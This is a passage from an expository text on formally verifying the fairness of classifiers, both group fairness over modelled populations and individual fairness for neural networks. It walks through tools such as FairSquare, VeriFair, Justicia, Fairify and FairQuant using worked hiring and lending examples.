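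All of these remedies require more people or more time. An employer that sees 20 applicants from a group each year cannot use any of them to get a narrow interval this year. The correct result for that employer to report is "inconclusive", which is better than a false pass but of little help to the 20 applicants. Drawing a stronger conclusion requires information from outside the sample, either from assumptions about the population or from examining the model's rules.

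## The case for proving group fairness over a modelled population

An employer with only 20 applicants from a group can still reason about people who have not yet applied, if it states what it assumes about them and can read its own model's rules. In *Fairness as a Program Property*, Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) proposed doing this by computer. They treat the decision-maker as a program and fairness as a property to prove about it, as software engineers prove that code never divides by zero. Every such proof needs a precondition, which describes the inputs the program may receive. Here the precondition is a population model. The property is usually a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates.

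Checking a program against a dataset doesn't show whether the dataset represents the people the program will be used on. A population model may also be wrong, but its assumptions are written down. If it sets women's average work experience at ten years, anyone can read that figure and dispute it.

### How FairSquare bounds a hiring rate

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) explain their tool, FairSquare, with a small example in *Quantifying Program Bias*. The population model is a short program that generates random applicants. It draws an ethnicity value from normal(0, 10), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and counts anyone above 10 as belonging to a minority. It draws a college rank from normal(25, 10), where a lower number is better, and years of experience from normal(10, 5). It then adds 5 to the rank of minority applicants, on the assumption that they tend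 to attend lower-ranked colleges.

The hiring program does not take ethnicity as an input. It hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus 5. The task is to prove or disprove that it hires minority applicants at more than 0.9 times the rate of everyone else.

FairSquare first joins the two programs, so that the applicants made up by one go straight into the other. Everything that happens next depends on the three random draws. Each possible run is therefore a point in three-dimensional space, with ethnicity, rank and experience as its coordinates. The runs in which the program hires a non-minority applicant fill a region of that space, which FairSquare describes with a logical formula $\varphi$. The probability of such a run is the volume of the region, with each part weighted by how likely the draws are to land there:

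$$\Pr[\text{hired and non-minority}] = \int_{\varphi} p_e \, p_c \, p_y \; de\,dc\,dy$$

where $p_e$, $p_c$ and $p_y$ are the bell curves for ethnicity, college rank and experience.

The weighted volume of a rectangular box is easy to find because it is the product of the probabilities of landing between the box's two limits on each axis. But the hiring region has a slanted edge, where experience equals rank minus 5, and no finite number of boxes fills it exactly. FairSquare packs non-overlapping boxes into the region, and their total weighted volume gives a lower bound on the region's probability. It does the same for the rest of the space, and subtracting that total from 1 gives an upper bound.

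For non-minority applicants, a flat picture with rank and experience is enough to show how this works. These five rectangles are a start:

| Rectangle | Program's decision | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 5 or better, any experience | Hire | 2.3% |
| Rank 5 to 15, more than 10 years | Hire | 6.8% |
| Rank 15 to 25, more than 20 years | Hire | 0.8% |
| Rank worse than 15, at most 10 years | Reject | 42.1% |
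| Rank worse than 25, 10 to 20 years | Reject | 23.9% |

The program hires at least the first three groups, just under 10% of non-minority applicants, and rejects at least the last two, so it hires at most 34%. The same rectangles put the rate for minority applicants between 4% and 20%. The ratio of the minority rate to the non-minority rate could therefore be anything from 0.12 to 2.1. That range includes the fairness threshold of 0.9, so FairSquare has to keep adding rectangles. The exact rates are about 19% for non-minority applicants and 9% for minority applicants, a ratio of 0.48, so the upper bound eventually drops below 0.9, which proves the program unfair. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the rule to count each year of experience five times. That raises the ratio to about 0.95, and the lower bound rises above 0.9, which proves the program fair.

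FairSquare finds the boxes with an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula. The formula requires a box that lies wholly inside the region and overlaps no earlier box. The solver could keep returning boxes that have zero width or contain almost no applicants, so FairSquare steers it towards likely applicants using a rough staircase approximation of each bell curve. A bad approximation slows the search but cannot make a bound false, because the tool computes each box's probability from the true curve.

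The finished set of boxes also serves as a certificate. Anyone who doubts the verdict can check it without trusting FairSquare or repeating its search, by confirming that each box lies where it should, that none overlap, and that the probabilities add up. For the second rectangle in the table, checking the least favourable corner is enough. An applicant with a rank of 15 and slightly more than 10 years of experience just satisfies the rule, so everyone else in the rectangle does too.

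### Why the tool settles for bounds

Computing such a volume exactly is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), even for a single convex shape with flat sides. The class #P contains the counting versions of many well-known hard problems, where the task is to count the solutions rather than decide whether one exists. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in #P. Nobody knows a fast method for any #P-hard problem.

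Measuring group fairness can involve a counting problem. Suppose an employer records 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, awards different points for each fact, and selects anyone whose total reaches a pass mark. If every fact is equally likely to be true or false, independently of the others, the selection rate is the number of passing combinations divided by all $2^{30}$ possible combinations, more than a billion. Finding the exact rate therefore means counting the passing combinations exactly.

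A verifier can often avoid this difficulty, because it only has to show which side of a threshold the ratio is on. For example, bounds of 0.3 and 0.7 are enough to show that the ratio is below a threshold of 0.9.

### One program, three populations

Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 13 small classifiers (decision trees, linear classifiers and tiny neural networks) trained on US census data to predict who has a high income. They had adjusted two of the classifiers in women's favour. They imagined an employer using the predictions to set salaries, and counted a classifier as fair if women received the high salary at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. They paired each classifier with three population models, giving 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 of them within the 15-minute limit on its main computation, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair.

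The smallest decision tree passed under one population model and failed under the other two. In the model where it passed, all attributes were independent, so sex was unrelated to anything the tree looked at. None of the decision trees used sex directly, and any program that ignores sex must pass under that assumption, so we can't learn anything about the tree from that pass. The other two models were Bayesian networks, which record which attributes depend on which and how strongly. In those models, women and men differed in the attributes the tree used, so their rates differed too.

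One of the adjusted classifiers passed under all three models. The researchers had shifted its pass mark to favour women, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 78%.

### The hiring example by hand

A simpler hiring rule makes the dependence on the population easy to calculate. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, use a program that hires anyone with a college rank of at most 5 or more than 5 years' experience. Rank follows normal(25, 10) for everybody. Experience follows normal(15, 5) for men and normal(10, 5) for women. The program rejects an applicant only if both conditions fail, so

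$$\Pr[\text{hired}] = 1 - \Pr[\text{rank} > 5] \times \Pr[\text{experience} \leq 5]$$

A rank of 5 is two standard deviations below the mean, so 97.7% of applicants have a worse rank. Five years of experience is two standard deviations below the mean for men but only one for women. In the last column of the table, women's mean experience drops to 8 years and nothing else changes.

| | Men, mean 15 years | Women, mean 10 years | Women, mean 8 years |
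|---|---|---|---|
| Rank worse than 5 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| At most 5 years' experience | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.274 |
| Hired | 0.978 | 0.845 | 0.732 |
| Ratio to men's rate | | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The same program passes the four-fifths rule with a mean of 10 years and fails with a mean of 8. The result changes at a mean of about 8.8 years. An employer free to write its own population model could choose a mean above that threshold so that its program passes.

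### VeriFair: proof by simulation

Two rectangles exactly cover the hiring region in that example because the program compares each attribute with a fixed number. Linear classifiers and neural networks combine attributes, which produces regions with slanted edges, and FairSquare slows down badly on the larger classifiers. Bastani and colleagues built VeriFair to avoid the geometry. It generates applicants from the population model, runs the classifier on them and counts the decisions, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the population model or the classifier.

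This resembles the statistical tests in the previous section, except that the applicants are simulated. A tester with 20 real applicants has to wait for more, whereas VeriFair can make thousands in seconds. It checks its estimates after every draw, so it needs a margin of error that remains valid whenever it stops. After $n$ simulated applicants from a group, the estimated rate is within

$$\varepsilon(\delta, n) = \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{3}{5}\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{5}{9}\ln(24/\delta)}{n}}$$

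of the true rate under the population model, with probability at least $1-\delta$. VeriFair combines the margins for the two groups into a margin for the ratio, and stops once the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold.

Bastani and colleagues usually set $\delta$, the chance of a wrong verdict, at $10^{-10}$, or one in ten billion. Such a small $\delta$ requires fewer extra samples than it might seem, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. In the original hiring example, VeriFair would need about 17,000 simulated applicants per group to confirm that the ratio is above 0.8, compared with about 6,200 if a 5% chance of error were allowed.

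If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, VeriFair will almost certainly never stop. Its interval keeps shrinking but continues to contain 0.8, so it doesn't show which side of the threshold the ratio is on. In the hiring example, this would happen at the mean of about 8.8 years, where the verdict changes. Bastani and colleagues prove that VeriFair stops with probability 1 if the ratio isn't exactly 0.8 and the rate it divides by isn't zero. FairSquare also fails to stop when the ratio is at the threshold, since its bounds never quite meet.

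VeriFair finished all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each and was the faster tool on 30. FairSquare solved 35 in this rerun, somewhat better than in its own paper, and the two tools gave the same answer on all 35. The largest neural network among these problems had only 37 parameters (adjustable numbers), including those of the population model.

Bastani and colleagues then tested a far larger system, a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs. The population model consisted of two more networks, one generating dog sketches like those drawn in the United States and the other like those drawn elsewhere. Classifier and generators together had about 16 million parameters. The specification was equal opportunity, with a minimum ratio of 0.85 between the recognition rates. At the $10^{-10}$ setting, VeriFair took about ten minutes to find that the network failed, with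 a ratio of about 0.59. Verification took much longer when the threshold was close to that ratio, even with a looser error limit. A threshold of 0.60 took 84 hours, and at 0.59 the researchers gave up after 96 hours.

VeriFair works at a larger scale than FairSquare, but its results are harder to check. FairSquare's boxes let an outsider check the result without repeating the work, while someone who doubts VeriFair has to run the simulation again. The one-in-ten-billion figure covers only the risk of unrepresentative random samples in the simulation. VeriFair would report the same confidence that the hiring program passes when women average 10 years' experience and that it fails when they average 8, but it can't determine which average is right. The sketch result likewise concerns drawings that a network generated, and it applies to human drawings only as far as the generator imitates them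 well.

### Learning the population from data

In practice, the obvious source for a population model is data. *Justicia* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2020) describes a verifier that estimates the necessary probabilities from a dataset. The verifier translates the classifier into a formula of true-or-false statements, then uses a stochastic satisfiability solver to compute the probability that the formula is true when the statements' truth values are random. An ordinary satisfiability solver would look for some combination of truth values that makes the formula true.

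Their example is a decision tree for health insurance that looks at fitness and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with fitness of at least 0.61 needs an income of at least 0.29, and anyone less fit needs at least 0.69. In the population as a whole, 41% pass the fitness test, 93% pass the lower income test and 9% the higher one. If these figures apply to every age group, the tree accepts

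$$0.41 \times 0.93 + 0.59 \times 0.09 \approx 0.43$$

of people over 40 and the same share of people under 40, which looks perfectly fair. But fitness falls with age and income rises. Among people of 40 and over, only 1% pass the fitness test, while 99% pass the lower income test and 18% the higher. For younger people the figures are 82%, 88% and 1%. The acceptance rates become

$$0.01 \times 0.99 + 0.99 \times 0.18 \approx 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.82 \times 0.88 + 0.18 \times 0.01 \approx 0.72$$

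The paper gives the first as 0.18. The ratio drops from 1 to about 0.26. The tree doesn't use age, so the entire gap comes from the population.

Justicia can also search for the worst-off combination of protected attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, and checking each separately is slow. Instead, the solver can search directly for the combinations with the highest and lowest acceptance rates. However, the published version of this shortcut uses the same probabilities for every group, so it would report no age gap for the insurance tree. Only the slower group-by-group method uses probabilities specific to each group.

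Even that version assumes that the other attributes are unrelated to each other within a group, unless the user adds constraints. *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, by Ghosh, Basu and Meel, presents a successor, FVGM, which drops this assumption. FVGM learns a Bayesian network from the data, so it can represent, for instance, that fitter people also earn more. It handles only linear classifiers, which add up weighted attributes and compare the total with a pass mark, like the scorecard above.

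Their worked example, put in terms of hiring, is a scorecard that gives one point for being in group A, one for a degree and one for a reference, deducts one for a gap in employment, and selects anyone with at least two points. Suppose 40% of applicants have a degree, 50% a reference and 30% a gap, all independently. Someone in group A needs one more point. With a degree, they are selected unless they have a gap and no reference, a chance of 0.85. Without a degree, they need a reference and no gap, a chance of 0.35. Group A's selection rate is therefore $0.4 \times 0.85 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 0.55$. Someone in group B needs a degree, a reference and no gap, so that group's rate is $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.14$. If instead 60% of group A and 30% of group B have degrees, the rates become 0.65 and 0.105, and the ratio of group B's rate to group A's falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

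For a longer scorecard, FVGM goes through the attributes one at a time and stores the answer for each number of points still needed, so it doesn't have to list every combination. This works well when the weights are small whole numbers. FVGM still has to go through the combinations of attributes that are in the Bayesian network, so a densely connected population takes a lot of computation.

In a comparison on 100 problems from five real datasets, FVGM solved all of them, VeriFair more than 90, Justicia about 80, and FairSquare at most five. To measure accuracy, Ghosh and colleagues also constructed populations for which they could calculate the right answer. For one type of linear classifier with five attributes, the true ratio of selection rates averaged 0.089. FVGM estimated 0.094, and every other tool gave at least 0.233. The researchers attributed the difference to correlations that the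 other tools left out. This omission is a fault in the population model more than in the proof method, since VeriFair had already worked with Bayesian networks on FairSquare's problems.

### If nobody knows the true population

All of these proofs are open to the objection that the true population is unknown. A correct proof can give a misleading certificate if it relies on a false assumption about the population. Even a small error can be enough, as in the hiring example, where the assumed average experience was off by two years.

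Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a government agency could publish an official population model, perhaps based on census data. Any organisation making important decisions by algorithm would then have to measure fairness against it. This would stop companies from choosing a convenient population and would make their results comparable. But official status would not make the model accurate for a particular employer, because the people who apply for a nursing job in one town are not a random sample of the country, and a census doesn't record interview scores. An official model seems better suited to setting a common minimum standard than to predicting outcomes for an employer's own applicants.

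Learning the model from the employer's own records brings it closer to the real applicants but reintroduces sampling error. Suppose the employer in the hiring example has records for only 20 women, with an average of 10 years' experience. Even if the bell curve and its standard deviation are right, the 95% interval for the true mean runs from 7.8 to 12.2 years. The program passes if the mean is above 8.8 and fails if it is below, so either result is possible within that interval. With 200 women, the interval would be 9.3 to 10.7, and the program would pass at every mean in it.

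The model still narrows the range. If the rates for men are known, using the model with the 20 records puts the ratio between about 0.74 and 0.95, while counting how many of the 20 women the program would hire puts it between roughly 0.70 and 1. The improvement comes entirely from assuming a bell curve, and it disappears if the real distribution has another shape. Ghosh and colleagues prove that Justicia's error shrinks as the dataset grows, but their bound contains an unspecified constant, so an employer can't use it to work out how far off a particular result might be. More data also doesn't help if the records leave out people whom the employer discouraged from applying.

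VeriFair can avoid the problem by using real applicants as they arrive instead of simulated ones. But it is then a statistical test, and at its usual settings it needs thousands of people to reach a verdict.

### Certificates for every nearby population

Another reply is to stop relying on a single population. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, certify a model for every population within a stated distance of the data. They measure that distance by imagining that one population is turned into the other by changing people's attributes. The simplest version of this "Wasserstein distance" is the smallest average change per person that would do it. If $P$ is the observed population, $\delta$ the distance allowed and $F(Q)$ the gap between the groups' rates in population $Q$, the certificate states that

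$$\sup_{Q \,:\, W(P,Q) \leq \delta} |F(Q)| \leq \varepsilon$$

In words, even the worst population within distance $\delta$ has a gap of at most $\varepsilon$.

There are infinitely many such populations, but finding the worst one is manageable. Take 100 applicants from each group and a pass mark of 60, with 50 selected from group A and 45 from group B. To widen the gap with the smallest change in scores, an adversary would lift rejected members of A over the mark and push selected members of B below it, starting with the people closest to it. Suppose four rejected members of A and six selected members of B are one point from the mark, and the certificate allows an average change of 0.05 points. Over 200 people, that allows a total change of 10 points, enough to move all ten. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 15. If the nearest people had been five points from the mark, the same total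 change would have moved only two, for a gap of 7 percentage points. A model that leaves few people close to its pass mark is therefore much easier to certify.

The algorithm, DRUNE, follows the same steps. It computes how far each person is from the decision boundary, ranks people by how much they would add to the gap per unit of budget, and allocates the budget from the top of the list down. Finding the distances is the hard part for neural networks and other models with curved boundaries.

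Small groups are again at a disadvantage. Ehyaei and colleagues derive a simple sufficient condition for the case where each person's attributes may change by at most $\delta$. It divides the share of all applicants within $\delta$ of the boundary by the share who belong to the smaller group, and adds the result to the observed gap. If 1% of applicants are that close, this adds 2 percentage points when the groups are equally large and 20 when the smaller group makes up 5% of applicants.

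The certificate can also cover sampling error. The researchers prove that, with high probability, the worst case computed from a large enough sample is at least as large as the true gap in the sampled population. To also cover shifts away from that population, the auditor has to widen the distance by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The researchers checked the first claim on a dataset of home-equity loan applications. They drew 1,000 people and trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The computed worst case usually exceeded the gap in the full dataset. Since every sample came from that dataset, the experiment tested protection against sampling error but not against a real change in who applies.

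Protection against every nearby population can be very pessimistic. In the hiring example, if half the applicants are women, lowering every woman's experience by 2 years is an average change of 1 year per applicant. A certificate has to allow at least that distance to cover the drop from 10 years to 8. But that distance also covers a population in which the reductions fall only on women who are not far above the 5-year cut-off. There the program would hire about 33% of women, compared with 73% after the even drop. A program could therefore fail the certificate because of a population that no employer would meet. Someone also has to choose the distance and decide how many places in the college rankings equal a year of experience, because the data don't determine either.

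The certificate does not cover some changes, however large a distance it allows. Ehyaei and colleagues hold fixed the size of each group and the share of each group with each true outcome, because they treat the records of group and outcome as reliable. A certificate for the employer's model in the first section would therefore not apply to the other town, where a larger share of group B was qualified.

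## The case for proving that a protected attribute never changes a decision

People who want to prove individual fairness think a rejected applicant is entitled to know whether the employer's model would have selected her if she had been a man. A proof about group rates cannot show this. In their view, a model has a defect if it treats even one pair of applicants differently only because of a protected attribute, however good the averages are.

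Averages can hide such pairs. Suppose a model rejects 50 women it would have selected if they had been men, and 50 men it would have selected if they had been women. If equal numbers of men and women apply and the model otherwise treats them alike, the selection rates are equal and demographic parity holds, but the model has rejected 100 people because of their sex. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) describes group fairness as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one.

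A proof of individual fairness also needs no population model. It covers every applicant the form allows, however unlikely, so it doesn't depend on estimates such as women's average work experience.

### Why it takes two runs

The narrow form of individual fairness, $f(x,g) = f(x,g')$ for all $x$, $g$ and $g'$, compares two decisions, so no single decision can violate it. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) use bank loans to show the difference between rules about one decision and rules about two. One run of the model is enough to violate the rule "A person with no income should be denied a loan." Checking the rule "If a person is denied a loan and their income falls, they should still be denied" takes two runs, one for each income. Computer scientists call the second kind of rule a 2-safety property, and individual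 fairness is another example.

This rules out the most common tools for verifying neural networks, which check robustness. A robustness verifier starts from one fixed input, such as a photo of a stop sign, and proves that small changes to it never alter the output. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024) point out in *FairQuant* that if the permitted changes were widened to cover all applicants, the verifier would pass only a model that gives everyone the same decision. Fairness verifiers instead compare two copies of the model that receive the same $x$ but different values of $g$.

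### A model with one neuron

A neuron in these networks adds up weighted inputs and replaces any negative total with 0. Here is a hiring model with a single neuron:

$$h = \max(0,\; x - 2g)$$

The interview score $x$ runs from 0 to 10, $g$ is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and the employer hires anyone whose $h$ is at least 3. The model in effect deducts two points from group B.

An applicant with a score of 4 is a counterexample. The employer hires the applicant in group A, where $h$ is 4, but not in group B, where $h$ is 2. The model is fair for scores below 3, because $h$ is under 3 in both groups, and for scores of 5 or more, because $h$ is at least 3 in both.

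A verifier has to find these ranges itself. It can do this by computing interval bounds, the lowest and highest values that $h$ can take over a range of scores. If the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits the range in half and computes bounds for each half. Each range in the table includes its lower end but not its upper end, except that 10 is included.

| Scores | $h$ in group A | $h$ in group B | Result |
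|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 8 | Undecided, so split |
| 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 | 3 to 8 | Fair: hires both |
| 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 3 | Undecided, so split |
| 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5 | Fair: rejects both |
| 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 3 | Undecided, so split |
| 3.75 to 5 | 3.75 to 5 | 1.75 to 3 | Unfair: hires only A |
| 2.5 to 3.75 | 2.5 to 3.75 | 0.5 to 1.75 | Undecided |

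After three splits, the verifier has proved the model fair on 75% of the range and unfair on 12.5%, with 12.5% undecided. More splits would shrink the undecided part but never eliminate it, because repeated halving never puts a boundary exactly at 3.

In larger networks, the bounds can also be too wide. Suppose two neurons both output $x$ and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but plain interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as unrelated and gives a range from −10 to 10. Symbolic intervals avoid this by keeping the formula $x - x$ for as long as possible.

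Another way is to give the whole question to an SMT solver, the kind of program that FairSquare used to find its boxes. The solver looks for a score at which the two copies disagree, splitting the search into cases by whether each neuron's total is negative. If $x$ is at most 2, group B's neuron outputs 0 and group A's outputs at most 2, so the employer rejects both. If $x$ is above 2, the copies disagree when $x \geq 3$ and $x - 2 < 3$, and the solver returns a solution such as 4. If neither case had a solution, the model would be provably fair. However, each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 100 neurons can produce $2^{100}$ cases, which is more than $10^{30}$.

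Mixed-integer programming represents the same cases with variables that must be 0 or 1. For group B, it writes $x - 2 = h - s$, where neither $h$ nor $s$ can be negative, and uses one of these variables to force either $h$ or $s$ to be zero. Everything else is linear, so an optimiser can look for the largest gap between the two copies' outputs. Here the largest gap is 2. It already occurs at a score of 9, where the employer hires both applicants, so a gap in outputs doesn't always mean a different decision.

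### The first tools only searched

Before anyone could prove this property for neural networks, researchers wrote programs to find violations. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) describes the early ones. Themis generates people at random and checks whether changing their protected attribute changes the decision. On the one-neuron model, about one random score in five would reveal the problem. Aequitas adds a second stage that searches near the violations it has already found, so after finding one at 4 it might try 3.9 and 4.1. Violations lie close to the cut-off, so later tools such as ADF and EIDIG follow the network's gradient, which indicates how to change an input to move the output fastest.

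Developers can use the pairs that these tools find to retrain a network. Huang and colleagues examined a census-income network before and after such retraining. Before it, changing protected attributes at random altered the decision for 9.3% of sampled records. The rate fell to between 1.0% and 2.6% in three retrained versions, but the researchers' own tool still found a violating pair in each. It also found pairs in four bank-marketing networks where random sampling had found none. A search can miss rare violations, so only a proof can rule them out.

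### Proofs that cover whole regions

Biswas and Rajan's tool, Fairify, first divides the input space into partitions, for example by age and working hours. Within one partition, many neurons output 0 whatever the input. In the one-neuron model, this happens to group B's neuron at every score below 2. Fairify proves which neurons are inactive, removes them and passes two copies of the smaller network to an SMT solver. The network is fair if the solver rules out a violation in every partition, and unfair if it finds a counterexample in any of them. If time runs short, Fairify can also remove neurons that were almost always inactive in simulations. The proof then applies only to the reduced network, which a developer could deploy in place of the original.

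Biswas and Rajan collected 25 networks that predict income, credit risk and customers' responses to bank marketing. According to Zhang and Sun's *Correct-By-Construction* (2025), Fairify found counterexamples in 19 of them, left six undecided and proved none fair. Each counterexample proves that a protected attribute can change that network's decision. The lack of networks proved fair may not be the tool's fault, because training only for accuracy doesn't require a network to ignore sex or age completely when it receives them as inputs. But Fairify can also be very slow. Zhang and Sun report that on one census network it got through only 21 of 16,000 partitions in almost three hours, finding counterexamples in 15 and leaving six undecided.

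FairQuant, a tool by Kim and colleagues, uses symbolic intervals and splits the input space only where necessary. Their example is a small hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and sex. That makes 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in sex. The first split separates scores of 4 and 5, where the bounds prove all 12 pairs fair. The second separates a score of 3, where they prove six more pairs fair, bringing the certified share to 60%. The remaining pairs include a violation in which the network hires a woman with a score of 1 and three years' experience but rejects a man with the same score and experience.

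Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on many networks trained on census, bank-marketing, German credit and COMPAS data. FairQuant often finished in seconds, while Fairify often reached the 30-minute limit after certifying none or only a tiny part of the input space. In their tests, Fairify could certify only networks with at most 100 neurons.

A result such as "certified for 80% of inputs" gives the share of possible inputs, which can differ greatly from the share of people. The one-neuron model is fair on 80% of scores, but if 60% of applicants score between 3 and 5, the attribute affects the decision for 60% of applicants. Converting one figure into the other requires a population model. In *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification*, Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues (2022) calculate both figures, with and without weighting each region of inputs by how many people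 it is likely to contain. The same model was fairest by both measures in 11 of their 16 trials.

Fairify can also check a stricter property that treats two people as similar even if, for example, their ages differ by up to five years. Almost no useful model can satisfy this property because, as with Dwork's condition, any pass mark gives different decisions to people who score just above it and people who score just below it.

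The same trade-off appears when a tool works on one person at a time. *NNV3* (2026), a toolbox for verifying neural networks, proved fairness for 87–89% of the census records it tried when only the sensitive attribute could change, taking under a second per record. But if the attribute has only two values, running the model twice shows whether the decision changes. A proof adds more when the other features can vary too, but the tool could verify a smaller share of records as the permitted variation grew.

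### Doubling the network

PyFair, a tool by Huang and colleagues, merges the two copies into a single network with three groups of inputs: the ordinary features, one value of the protected attribute, and a different value of it. It outputs 1 if the copies disagree and 0 if they agree. The researchers prove that the original model has a violating pair exactly when some valid input makes the merged network output 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, a 2026 survey, describes this kind of duplication as a way to turn the fairness question into an ordinary network-verification problem.

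PyFair then explores the merged network by concolic testing, which combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning. It runs one input, records which neurons were active, and uses a solver to find an input that would take a different path. On the one-neuron model, it might start with a score of 1, which both copies reject. The solver might then return 2.5, which activates group B's neuron, but both copies still reject it. A search for a score that raises group A's output to 3 or more might return 4, on which the copies disagree. If PyFair works through every path without finding a disagreement, the model is fair.

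The method is good at finding violations. A simpler version, which starts from 1,500 records and changes one at a time, found violating pairs in 23 of Fairify's 25 networks. Its successful searches took between half a minute and ten hours. Fairify had found violating pairs in 19 of the networks within 30 minutes, including one where the simpler version found none. When there were several protected attributes, searching the doubled network found violations in 15 of 17 cases.

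Proving fairness was less successful. Huang and colleagues made five credit networks fair by setting every weight on the protected attribute to zero. The weights alone show that these networks ignore the attribute, but PyFair proved it for only two of them within the 30-minute limit. One proof took 40 seconds and the other finished two seconds before the limit. The proofs also apply to the network as a set of equations, and the researchers warn that rounding in the deployed software could make it behave differently.

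### How far one person's score can move

A counterexample shows that a protected attribute can affect someone's result, but not how much. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of severity in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*. They hold a person's other features fixed and try different combinations of protected attributes such as race, sex and age. They then divide the score range, 0 to 1, into bands of 0.05 and count how many bands the network's scores for that person fall into. A model is *k*-discriminant if one person's possible scores fall into *k* bands. For example, scores of 0.31, 0.33, 0.58 and 0.91 occupy three bands, so *k* is 3.

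Ruling out large values of *k* takes up to $k+1$ copies of the network, which quickly becomes impractical. HyFair, a tool by Akash and colleagues, therefore uses mixed-integer programming to find one violating pair and a randomised search to look for worse cases. They ran it on 20 census and bank-marketing networks with 10 to 318 neurons, and it found more violating pairs than Fairify in 17 of them. On one census network, HyFair took half a second on average to find the first pair, compared with 82 seconds for Fairify.

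In four-hour searches, six of the 12 census networks reached the maximum *k* of 20. In each, for some possible person, changing only protected attributes could move the score from the bottom band to the top. Such extreme cases can be rare. On another census network, only about four of some 2,200 violations reached that network's maximum of 19.

The researchers also trained a decision tree to describe where large values of *k* occur, and set the model to give no decision there. On one census network, this reduced the violations the search found from about 1,660 to seven. The employer or lender needs another way to decide the cases left undecided.

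HyFair's fairness certificates are less convincing. Akash and colleagues say they certified two of the bank networks as fair, and they left both out of the later search. But in their comparison, Fairify found violating pairs in both networks, and in one the scores spread over about five bands. A sound method cannot certify a network that has a violating pair. The solver may have found no pair within its 100-second limit, and the researchers may have counted that as a proof. They acknowledge that their certification depends on the time limit and the starting point.

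All these networks are small and work on forms with a fixed set of fields, unlike the transformers behind language models.

### Training a network to stay fair

Zhang and Sun try to avoid checking a finished network. A network whose weights are all zero is fair but useless, because it gives everyone the same answer. They instead start with tiny random weights, have Fairify prove that this starting network is fair, and then train it in a way meant to keep it fair.

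The first step worked on all six datasets, which covered income, bank marketing, credit, reoffending, health and law school. Each proof took 2 to 38 minutes. These networks are easy to verify because they have learned almost nothing. The network for census data was right 75% of the time, roughly the accuracy it would get by predicting a low income for everybody.

During training, the algorithm sometimes replaces a person's protected attribute with a different value chosen at random. Survey researchers use the same technique, called randomised response, to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The replacement rate is set so that training's updates to certain weights cancel out on average across the groups.

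Changing the protected attribute never altered the finished networks' decisions for anyone in the test data, while it altered an ordinary network's decisions for 74% of people in the law-school data. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average, although on the COMPAS data it dropped from 72.5% to 67.8%. Training on the census data took about two minutes, 2% longer than usual. The method also ran on a network with 8.4 million parameters, far larger than any that Fairify has verified.

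Zhang and Sun describe the finished networks as certified, but their main theorem shows only that an updated network is *expected* to be fair. An average of zero does not guarantee a property that must hold for everyone. In the one-neuron model with the deduction removed, $h = \max(0, x - wg)$ and $w$ is 0. If random variation in one training step leaves $w$ at 0.01, applicants who score between 3 and 3.01 get different decisions in the two groups. A test on a few thousand people could easily miss them. Zhang and Sun used Fairify on the starting networks but ordinary test data on the finished ones, so they have a good test result for the finished networks, not a proof.

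*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) aims for a stricter guarantee by altering trained networks, with proofs that do not rely on probability.

A much simpler way to guarantee the property is to never give the network the protected attribute, but Zhang and Sun's comparison doesn't include such a network. A proof is more useful when the attribute has to remain an input and only some decisions must ignore it. Fairify can check this for a specific group, such as loan applicants who finished high school and work in sales.

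### Postcodes and other proxies

Critics say the property cannot be worth much if a system can pass by leaving out the attribute. The postcode rule in the first section would get a perfect certificate, although it selected 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

To expose such proxies, Borca-Tasciuc and colleagues report two numbers. The first is the share of people whose decision would change if only their protected attribute changed. The second, net preference, is the difference between the two populations' acceptance rates when a single group's acceptance rule is applied to both. For the postcode rule, the first is zero and the second is 30 percentage points.

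The same remedy can affect the two numbers differently. When the researchers randomly shuffled race in the training data, the models relied less on race itself but still relied on proxies for it. Adding training examples near the points where changing race would alter the decision reduced both numbers. On COMPAS and census data, careful training cut unfairness by an average of 65% and lowered a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by less than 1%. But the method doesn't scale well, because with 11 categorical features of 10 options each, it would have to process $10^{11}$ combinations.

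People who prove individual fairness can reply that direct use of race or sex is worth ruling out even if other problems remain. But they have to state that the certificate rules out only direct use. Deciding which indirect effects are unfair requires a causal model of how the attribute influences other features.

### Swapped people who cannot exist

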